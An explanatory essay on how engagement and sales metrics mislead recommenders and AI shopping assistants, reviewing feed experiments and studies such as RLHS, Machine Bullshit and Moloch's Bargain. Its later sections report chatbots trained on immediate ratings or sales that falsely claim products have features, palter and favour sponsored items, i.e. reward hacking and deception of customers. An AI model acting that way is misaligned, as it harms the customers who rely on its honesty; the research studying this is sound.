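Readers also felt slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked tweets would make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users return. The data supported their other four main hypotheses, but not this one. They also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, and its answers were in the same direction as the readers'.

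Twitter's internal A/B tests had already shown that the ranked timeline raised engagement, measured by time spent on the site. If the chronological list is the base policy and what users say they want is the true reward, the result of Laidlaw and colleagues' test for reward hacking depends on which tweets are counted. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked selection, so the ranking was not hacking its reward. For political tweets, the ranked selection was worse than the chronological one, which counts as reward hacking under this test.

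The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly 20 that person had judged. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's ranking, and they left readers happier.

But the list became less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly from their views under Twitter's ranking. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. Users' preferences did not cover other people's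 interests, so those had to be added to the ranking separately.

The third timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so it may not show what a platform could achieve by choosing from all available tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological list reflects the ranking as well as people's own choices, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

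### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit measured reactions to individual tweets. To find lasting effects, researchers have to change someone's feed and wait. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Engagement fell and the political content in their feeds changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

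In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24% of the users had been using the chronological feed and the rest had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

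The ranking promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This would help explain why switching off a ranking can appear to have no effect even if the ranking has changed people. It is also possible that the minority who had chosen a chronological feed would have reacted differently anyway. A shop that tested its recommender by switching it off for some customers would face a similar problem if the recommender had already changed their habits or tastes.

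Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being or on affective polarisation, hostility towards the opposing party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) does report an effect on polarisation from targeting hostile content directly. A language model checked political posts on X for eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week, a browser extension moved flagged posts down some users' feeds and added more to others', while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

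Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in a survey after the experiment.

It is less clear whether making feeds less hostile reduces engagement. The 2024 version of the paper reported no significant change, but according to The Decoder, the version published in *Science* in 2025 found that people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog added that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. In the 2024 version, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, which complicates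 the idea that hostility drives engagement.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the longest of these experiments, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five rankings. One ranking added news from a politically varied set of reliable outlets, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage.

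On average, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. That is small, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially if they received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

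Time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19. If X's ranking had already maximised time on the site, no change could have increased it. So some of the apparent conflict between a platform's business and its users may come from a ranking that serves neither especially well. These figures cover only desktop browsing, and most people use social media on their phones.

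### Why more use can mean less benefit

People sometimes keep doing things they would rather stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a media platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because the guests have emptied it. Some of the guests may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away. If they had finished a bowl of salad instead, the host could safely have guessed that they wanted more.

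In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a person's visit to a platform, which consists of one item after another:

1. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, there is a probability q that it still wants more.
2. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self. If it does, the person moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
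3. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time. The averages for a visit are:

- items consumed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)
- net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the time when the reflective self is still enjoying the visit. The part with p covers the overrun, when the person gains nothing more but the impulsive self carries on. The table shows invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

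| Content | q | p | Items consumed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

When visits grow from five items to ten, a platform cannot tell from their length whether it has doubled the user's benefit or removed it. If p rises past the point where the benefit is gone, the user's reflective self foresees a loss and stops visiting, so engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, engagement peaks where the user gets no net benefit. They suggest this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

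Content that is hard to put down can still be good for people. Suppose that raising p also makes each item more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. With q still at 0.8, net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the average visit lasts nearly 14 items. Engagement rises throughout, so a platform whose first increases in p helped users could not tell from engagement alone when to stop raising it.

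The platform in this model tries only to make its users happy. It fails because it infers what they want from what they do, which is a failure of direct alignment in Korinek and Balwit's sense. The model is theoretical and isn't based on measurements. It assumes that the reflective self is always right and can accurately predict how a visit will turn out. Someone who underestimates the overrun might keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off.

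Features such as autoplay make it easier to keep using a platform on impulse, and regulators have begun to examine them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender. TikTok disputed the finding, and companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

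### Content that most people tolerate and a few love

Engagement can also mislead when users have good self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows two items at a time. On each visit, the user picks the one they would enjoy more or leaves without picking either. Engagement counts every pick as 1, however much the user enjoyed it.

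Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share of users and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. If 1% of users are fans, for example, each fan values a niche item at 99. Individual items also vary at random around these averages.

If fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing two popular items every time, so it never discovers who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one popular and one niche item. The policy updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan after every pick, and switches to two popular items if the estimate falls below its starting level.

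The results depend on the discount factor, which is higher if the platform gives later visits more weight.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

Engagement drops very little on a patient platform, because the policy tests users only briefly and most of them can still pick a popular item during the test. The fans benefit on every visit after that. Neither policy measures enjoyment, so the platform can increase it without knowing how much enjoyment there is.

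The 53.4% depends heavily on the set-up, though. If only one user in 1,000 is a fan, the model raises the value of a niche item to that fan from 99 to 999, so the average gain stays large however few people receive it. In further simulations that did not assume the platform knew these values, a similar policy still produced large gains with little loss of engagement under some distributions of taste. The percentage seems less sound than the general point that a metric that counts choices cannot distinguish mild approval from delight.

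### Is checkout value a better signal?

Besbes and colleagues list purchases as an engagement signal, alongside clicks and viewing time. Their argument applies most directly to a shop that ranks by purchase probability, because a sale counts once whether the buyer is delighted or merely satisfied. Checkout value also includes the price, but the price is the same for every buyer.

Payment is still better evidence than a click of what a customer values. Clicking on an £80 kettle shows curiosity, whereas buying it shows that the customer expected it to be worth at least £80 to them. Having to pay also gives customers a chance to reconsider. At StubHub, many people who had chosen a ticket gave up when they saw the fee. Saved cards and offers to pay later weaken this check, and shops put sweets by the till to sell to people who buy without stopping to think.

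Engagement and checkout value share a more basic flaw, because each measures what a person gives up. Kleinberg and colleagues' model subtracts time spent watching from the user's benefit, just as consumer surplus subtracts the price. Either measure can therefore rise without the person being better off.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. A feed has no natural end, whereas few people who have just bought a kettle buy another. The overrun that Kleinberg and colleagues describe is easier to imagine in a clothes app that people browse every evening. Frequent use also lets a feed collect data on what a person finds hard to resist much faster than a shop selling kettles can. The political experiments have little relevance to shops, because they mainly measure how a feed affects people's views of each other, while an overpriced kettle mostly harms the buyer.

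Timing favours engagement, or at least the kind that measures viewing time.

| Signal | Cost to the person | When the system records it |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Almost nothing | Before use |
| Purchase | Money | Before use |
| Watch time | Time | During use |
| Return or survey answer | Effort | Usually after use |

A platform can tell from watch time that a viewer left a worthless video after 30 seconds, but the buyer of a leaking kettle has already paid, so the platform learns of the problem only through a return or a complaint.

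## Do AI shopping assistants have the same problem?

An AI shopping assistant is a chatbot that answers questions about products and suggests what to buy. Amazon released one called Rufus in February 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. Walmart's is called Sparky, and the American supermarket group Albertsons has offered several. All of them run on a large language model, a system that generates text. Like a ranked list, an assistant can favour the expensive kettle when it chooses which products to mention, but it also writes the sales pitch for those products.

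### What changes in a conversation

In the earlier kettle example, Kettle B costs £80, is worth £70 and sells only because shoppers overrate it. A recommender can find such a kettle in the catalogue and put it at the top of the page, but it relies on shoppers already overrating it. An assistant can cause them to overrate a kettle by what it tells them. If a customer asks whether a kettle switches itself off when it boils dry, answering yes makes a sale more likely, whether or not it is true.

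An assistant can also do this without stating an outright falsehood. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, speech made without regard for the truth, and sorts it into four main types. The examples here are invented.

| Type | Meaning | Example from a kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claim | An assertion without evidence | "It will outlast any other kettle at this price." |
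| Paltering | True statements that mislead | "Buyers love how fast it boils", about a kettle that many of them returned because it leaked |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a commitment | "It may help to lower your energy bills." |
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language with no substance | "It brings character to every morning." |

An assistant can also omit more products than a list does. Its reply may name only one or two kettles, whereas a page of ten lets a shopper see that a cheaper one exists.

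Conversation has advantages for the customer too. People tell an assistant what they need and how much they want to spend, which shows their goals much better than a click does. They can also ask about the leak. An assistant that answered accurately would correct many of the overestimates that make Kettle B profitable. Whether customers get that benefit depends largely on how companies train and evaluate these systems.

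### The figures that retailers report

Retailers mostly describe their assistants' success in terms of sales. In January 2026 Albertsons' chief executive, Susan Morris, told investors that its Ask AI search was increasing basket size by 10% among customers who used it, according to PYMNTS's *Albertsons Says AI Shopping Assistant Increased Customers’ Basket Size by 10%*. In August Jill Pavlovich, who runs the company's digital shopping, gave The Wall Street Journal a figure of 26%. PYMNTS's *Albertsons AI Assistants Drive Immediate 26% Basket Growth Among Early Adopters* reports that this increase applies to the more comprehensive assistants, which find recipes and ingredients to suit a customer's diet.

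Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, said in February 2026 that shoppers who use Sparky, its AI assistant, build baskets about 35% bigger than other shoppers do (Digiday, *Walmart says AI users build 35% bigger baskets than others*). By November he put the figure at 40% (etailment, *Walmart*, 2026).

Amazon has measured Rufus in several ways. On a call in autumn 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said he expected Rufus to bring in over $10 billion a year in additional sales (Fortune, 2025). PPC Land later put the figure for 2025 at nearly $12 billion. The 50% figure in the table comes from Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026).

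| Company | Date | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Autumn 2025 | Users 60% more likely to complete a purchase |
| Albertsons | January 2026 | Baskets 10% larger with Ask AI |
| Walmart | February 2026 | Users' order value about 35% higher than non-users' |
| Albertsons | August 2026 | Order value 10% higher with conversational search, 26% higher with fuller assistants |
| Amazon | October 2026 | Users spend 50% more than non-users |
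| Walmart | November 2026 | Baskets 40% larger on average |

These figures do not show that the assistants caused the difference, because customers choose when to use them. The consultancy Okoone points out that someone planning several recipes has reason both to use a comprehensive assistant and to buy more food.

Suppose a supermarket receives 1,000 orders, some of them £40 top-ups and some £80 weekly shops. Its assistant has no effect on what anyone buys, but people use it more for the weekly shop because there is more to plan.

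| | Top-up orders (£40) | Weekly shops (£80) | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 100 | 150 | £64.00 |
| Did not use it | 500 | 250 | £53.33 |

The average order is worth 20% more with the assistant, even though the assistant sold nothing extra. Comparing the same customers with and without it would not solve the problem, since each might use it only for the weekly shop. Pavlovich's wording does not make clear which comparison Albertsons made.

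Average order value can also rise if an assistant helps people combine orders. A customer who places one £80 order instead of two £40 orders doubles their average order value without spending more. People may also ask the assistant about products they already intend to buy, which could explain Amazon's 60%.

Unless Amazon subtracted what customers would have bought anyway, its $10 billion figure is closer to the sales attributed to Rufus than to the sales Rufus caused. The company calls the sales "incremental", which suggests that Rufus caused them, but ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $ 10 billion in sales* (2025) reports that the figure takes into account a seven-day rolling attribution window. Such a window usually credits a tool with purchases that people make within a week of using it.

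An A/B test would answer the question if it offered the assistant to a random half of customers and compared the average order in each half, including customers who didn't use the assistant. The measured increase would probably be smaller. If a fifth of the customers offered the assistant used it, and it raised their orders from £50 to £55, the average for that half would rise by only £1, or 2%.

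How companies describe the figures also matters. In February Furner compared Sparky's users with other customers, but etailment reported him as saying in November that Sparky makes baskets larger. If the November figure rests on the same comparison as the February one, it is no better evidence that Sparky has an effect.

Even a proven increase in order value would not show whether customers benefited. Pavlovich says people who use the fuller assistants add more "because they're not forgetting items", which would be good for them, but order value would also rise if they bought things they did not need.

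### Ratings before and after the purchase

Developers may train a shopping assistant on something other than sales. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A shop would most obviously ask its customers for this feedback at the end of the chat. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *RLHS* that, to their knowledge, companies that train advice chatbots this way use feedback on the conversation rather than on its outcome, and they cite Rufus as an example.

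A customer who has just decided to buy a television hasn't watched it yet, so their rating depends partly on how good they expect it to be. The chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. The researchers propose collecting the rating after the customer finds out how the purchase went. They simulated the outcomes because letting real purchases go wrong would be slow and expensive.

Their virtual shop sold ten kinds of product. In each scenario, the customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three items with eight features each. Only the chatbot could access the table of features, which sometimes left a feature unspecified. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer. It generated questions for the chatbot, selected one of the items or none, and ranked one of two such conversations above the other.

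In one version of the training, it judged the conversations immediately. In the other, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), it first received information about the outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement. The researchers scored how well each customer actually did:

- no purchase = 0
- purchase that fails the requirement = −1
- purchase that meets it = lowest price of any item that meets it ÷ price paid

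A customer who needs an 8K television and pays £1,200 when another would have cost £900 scores 0.75.

Training Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the customers' true score fell below zero. This is reward hacking even by Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter test, because customers ended up worse off than before the training. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Under hindsight training, satisfaction and the true score rose together. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and university courses showed a similar pattern.

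They then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, on 200 people. Each person received a shopping requirement, chose questions from a short menu and read replies the chatbot had generated in advance. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

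| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An average below zero means that customers of the first chatbot would, as a group, have been better off buying nothing. Yet they gave slightly higher ratings at the end of the chat than the other group did, so a shop that surveyed them then would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

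Hindsight ratings work because a chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television but can't change the television's resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating even if the simulated outcomes are inaccurate, as long as the errors are unrelated to what it told the customer.

Hindsight was easier in the experiment than it would be in a real shop. The outcome arrived within minutes and concerned a single feature, whereas a kettle might take a year to leak. Participants judged purchases for an assigned task, so they lost none of their own money on a bad one. A language model produced the training ratings, although the researchers separately checked how well such ratings matched people's.

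Neither version of the training used checkout value. But a payment, like an immediate rating, comes before the customer has used the product, so training on payments could encourage the same exaggeration. It would also give a chatbot no reward for truthfully telling a customer that none of the televisions is suitable.

### When claims stop following the evidence

*Machine Bullshit*, by several of the same researchers, used the virtual shop to test how RLHF had changed the chatbot. They took the cheapest of the three items and changed only what the chatbot's table showed about the feature the customer had requested. A cheap item with the right feature makes a customer happiest, so the chatbot has the strongest incentive to exaggerate about this item. Across 3,600 scenarios, they recorded how often Llama-3-8B claimed the item had the feature.

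| What the table showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the chatbot gave customers the answer they hoped for in about two-thirds of the cases where its own table contradicted it.

One possible explanation is that training had damaged the model's grasp of the facts. To check, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to an answer as an estimate of its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

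index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement to the customer. The index is close to 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs and close to 1 when it asserts things regardless of them. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which suggests that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts but not much more confused about them.

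The researchers also estimated how much each type of misleading language harmed the customer, using the same true score. Before RLHF, paltering reduced the score by 0.49 and unverified claims reduced it by 0.58. After RLHF, paltering reduced it by 0.89, while the effect of unverified claims had barely changed. Paltering is also hard for a shop to catch, because checking each sentence against the product data would find nothing wrong.

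These labels are less certain than the counts of false claims. A language model assigned them. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges often disagreed with each other.

Misleading language can increase without further training. In another test, the researchers instructed several chatbots to serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. A shop could therefore cause the problem through its instructions alone. Telling the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, and in GPT-4o-mini it increased paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 11.5%.

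### Training a model to win sales

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to a shop's incentives by rewarding models for winning customers. They took descriptions of electronics from Amazon and had a model write two sales pitches for each product. Twenty simulated customers, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a different biography, gave their thoughts on the pitches and chose one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts.

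The trained models, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025), then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new products. GPT-4o checked for pitches that contradicted the product description.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.93% | 2.60% |
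| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.52% | 1.27% |

Misrepresentation increased in all four cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the paper's headline result, a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, combines figures from two training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the other method, which increased sales by 5.93 points.

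The 14.0% is also a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. That is far too few to explain six more wins per hundred contests, so most of Llama's gain must have come from something else, perhaps better writing. Qwen became more misleading, but its sales barely rose. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that training on sales can make a model less truthful, but it does not show that the falsehoods increased sales.

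People responded to Llama's pitches much as the simulated customers had. When El and Zou showed participants pairs of descriptions, the participants preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). They didn't have to pay for the products, and they didn't learn whether the products matched the descriptions.

The effect in the virtual shop was far larger, probably because the customers there asked about one decisive feature. Falsely saying that a product had it could win the sale, whereas someone writing a pitch can usually find something true to emphasise. The models trained in these experiments were also all small, and retailers may well use larger ones with more training in honesty. The 67.9% is therefore not an estimate of how often Rufus or Sparky misleads customers.

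### Sponsored products

A company can also tell its chatbot to favour a product because an advertiser has paid for it. Wu, Liu and colleagues studied this kind of conflict of interest in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026) repeats four of their experiments on twelve models. For GPT-3.5, one of the older models, its result was within four percentage points of the original's central estimate. The paper also identifies three faults that can go unnoticed in such experiments because the original description does not rule them out.

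Customers can defend themselves by asking for a table, as the paper's title suggests. A request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model tested. In the kettle example, a table would put the £30 kettle beside the sponsored £80 one, so the customer could see roughly what a ranked page would have shown.

However, a customer has to suspect that they need the table. Anyone who trusts the first answer gets the sponsored product, and those are presumably the people an advertiser most wants to reach. *Just Ask for a Table* also makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, which neither educating users nor comparison sites would deal with. For example, a table comparing the prices and ingredients of two diet pills might not help someone who should take neither.

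### Assistants that buy

Some assistants now complete the purchase. Amazon's has a feature called Auto Buy, which can buy a product automatically when it falls to a price the customer has set (Modern Retail, 2026). Another feature, Buy for Me, places orders with other online shops for the customer.

A customer who delegates a purchase to an AI assistant may not see the price until the receipt arrives, which removes the chance to reconsider at the checkout. An automated buyer could be harder to exploit in other ways, since it doesn't get tired and can read every description. Whether it chooses well depends on its own biases, and sellers have a reason to learn what those are.

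In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and let AI agents choose products from it. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and labels to measure how much each affected the choice. The agents, which ran on models from 2025, favoured the top row of the page, although different models preferred different columns. They avoided products with a "sponsored" label and favoured those the platform endorsed.

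Cheaper and better-rated products also did better, as they would with human shoppers, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models. The researchers then had another AI agent make small changes to a seller's product description to suit the buying agents. Some products gained a substantial share of sales from the new description alone. This resembles the simulation in *CHASE*, in which sellers copied whatever features earned a high rank, except that here the agent that reads the description also makes the purchase.

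Sellers may use agents too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which customers' agents contacted businesses' agents, compared their offers and paid. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search results were perfect, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

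An agent that takes the first offer is doing its job badly, not hacking a reward on the seller's behalf. But if businesses learn that faster replies win sales, they will put more effort into replying quickly and less into the offer, just as a shop that measures only sales puts effort into appearance.

### Who pays for the advice

The best recommendation for an assistant's owner can depend on how the owner earns money. In the earlier example, Kettle A costs £30 and 50% of the people who see it buy it, while Kettle B costs £80 and 35% buy it. The table uses invented rates to compare the owner's expected earnings from recommending each kettle under different payment arrangements.

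| Source of income | Kettle A | Kettle B | More profitable to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% commission on sales | £0.75 | £1.40 | B |
| £1 fee for each sale | £0.50 | £0.35 | A |
| 60p from B's maker for each recommendation | £0 | £0.60 | B |
| Customer's subscription | Same | Same | Neither |

A percentage commission gives an independent chatbot the same incentive as a shop that maximises checkout value, even if the chatbot has no stock. A flat fee per sale gives it an incentive to recommend whatever sells most often, which in this case is also better for the customer. With a subscription, the chatbot's owner gains from good advice only if it keeps people subscribing, but doesn't earn more when a customer buys the worse kettle.

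OpenAI has tried more than one of these arrangements. When it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid a fee on each completed sale, and the company said the fee would not affect which products appeared. In January 2026 it announced it would test adverts for some users in the United States, labelled and separate from the chatbot's answers. A separate advert is less worrying than a sponsored answer because users can tell the advert from the answer, but outsiders cannot easily check whether commercial interests have also influenced the answer.

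Retailers earn money from their own assistants through sales and, increasingly, advertising. In November 2025 Amazon began rolling out a new advert format alongside Rufus. Sostav's *Рекламная выручка Amazon выросла на 11%* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes another format, Branded Conversations, for the Alexa voice assistant. Amazon took $19.6 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. Walmart's American advertising revenue grew by 37% in its third quarter, while total sales grew by 5.2%.

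Outside agents threaten this income because they can find products without the shopper seeing an advert. The agents in Allouah and colleagues' tests also avoided sponsored products. The Daily Upside's *Amazon Suffers Untimely E-Commerce Slowdown* suggests that such agents could shrink Amazon's advertising business. Amazon has barred Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its site and blocks ChatGPT from collecting its product data. Jassy said in October 2026 that he expected to work with outside agents eventually, but that Alexa for Shopping would be the main agent people use to shop at Amazon.

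## Do competition and repeat custom correct the incentive?

A shop that sells people things they regret risks losing them as customers. They are spending their own money, and they can return what disappoints them or easily switch to a competitor. On this argument, maximising checkout value goes wrong only if the shop looks at too short a period, because serving customers well earns the most over the years. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, any harm to customers would then be a failure of direct alignment, and the shop would have its own reasons to fix it.

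Suppose a shop can choose between two rankings. A helpful one earns £4 in profit per visit, and 10% of customers leave for good after each visit. A misleading one earns £6, but 20% leave after each visit. Ignoring interest:

lifetime profit = profit per visit ÷ share of customers who leave after each visit

| Visits counted | Profit per customer, helpful ranking | Profit per customer, misleading ranking |
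|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.00 | £6.00 |
| 5 | £16.38 | £20.17 |
| 10 | £26.05 | £26.78 |
| 20 | £35.14 | £29.65 |
| All | £40.00 | £30.00 |

The helpful ranking moves ahead at the eleventh visit. Someone who buys groceries every week reaches that visit in ten weeks, but someone who buys one household appliance a year takes ten years.

Planning for the long term corrects the incentive only if enough customers leave when they are misled. If the misleading ranking drove away only 14% of customers after each visit, its lifetime profit would be about £43, and the shop would earn more by misleading people however far ahead it looked.

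### Google's long-term advert experiments

Some of the best evidence that companies benefit from considering long-term effects comes from Google's search page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured "ads blindness", in which people who see poor adverts learn to ignore adverts in general. The opposite, "sightedness", occurs when good adverts make people more willing to click.

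An ordinary A/B test cannot isolate this learning. If half the users see extra adverts for three months, their clicks change because there are more adverts to click on, and also because they are getting used to ignoring them. The first effect is often much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the site. Google therefore added two comparisons in which both groups see the same page:

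1. After the test ends, everyone sees the same adverts for a while. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people learned during the test.
2. While the test is running, Google also shows the extra adverts to a fresh random sample of users each day. These users almost always see the ordinary page. Comparing them with people who have seen the extra adverts for weeks reveals the learning as it happens.

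In an invented example, extra adverts raise revenue by 5% at first. Three months later, people who have been seeing them click 7% less often than people seeing them for the first time. Revenue is then about 2% lower than before the change (1.05 × 0.93 = 0.977). Like the bug that raised Bing's revenue, the extra adverts would look successful in a short test.

Google tracked ten changes to the number of adverts or how it ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the adverts they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same work, measures quality by how relevant the adverts are and how good the linked pages are. The researchers built a model that predicts the long-term effect from early measurements, and Google used it to judge later experiments.

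In 2011 Google changed its advert auction to put more weight on whether users were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search page by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they give no revenue figures.

Google's users could correct its incentive without leaving. When they clicked on fewer adverts, Google lost money, because advertisers pay for clicks. The nearest equivalent in a shop would be customers who stop trusting its recommendations. Shoppers would probably learn more slowly than Google's users, because people search far more often than they buy kettles and can judge the page behind an advert within seconds.

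Even Google found the effect hard to measure. Each study typically took about three months, so the researchers had few results to build their model on, and they found reactions to changes in the page's design much harder to predict.

### Personalised rankings and cheaper goods

Evidence from shops also suggests that commercial recommenders can serve customers well. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2023), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers searched and bought more. The researchers then used a model of shoppers' behaviour to work out what the retailer's algorithm was maximising. The algorithm put some weight on profit, but the personalised rankings still substantially increased consumer surplus.

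This recommender passes Laidlaw and colleagues' test because customers did better with it than with the bestseller list. They might have done better still if the retailer had ignored profit. But a model of this kind, like Heymann and colleagues' simulation, can fail to count the loss to a customer who overrates a product.

Korganbekova and Zuber's *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (2024) reports a similar experiment with 9 million people at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber worked. It ran from January 2020 to December 2021 and followed customers after they bought something. Customers who saw personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a purchase than those who saw bestsellers, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. People who return a sofa have seen it at home, so returns are evidence of some mistakes that don't show up in sales figures. But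 the experiment did not compare a ranking that maximised revenue with one that maximised satisfaction.

In their simulations, when browsers' privacy rules leave Wayfair with poorer data, its recommendations get worse and the average benefit to a consumer falls from $25 to $18. Wayfair's immediate profit changes relatively little, because the worse recommendations favour large sellers, whose products are cheaper to ship. A manager who looked only at that profit would have little reason to prevent the loss to customers.

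Ranking by conversion, the share of people who buy, can also help customers by favouring cheaper items. Raut (2026) explains in *The Hidden Dimension of Relevance* that low-priced items tend to sell more easily because buyers risk less, so a model trained on past sales learns to rank them first.

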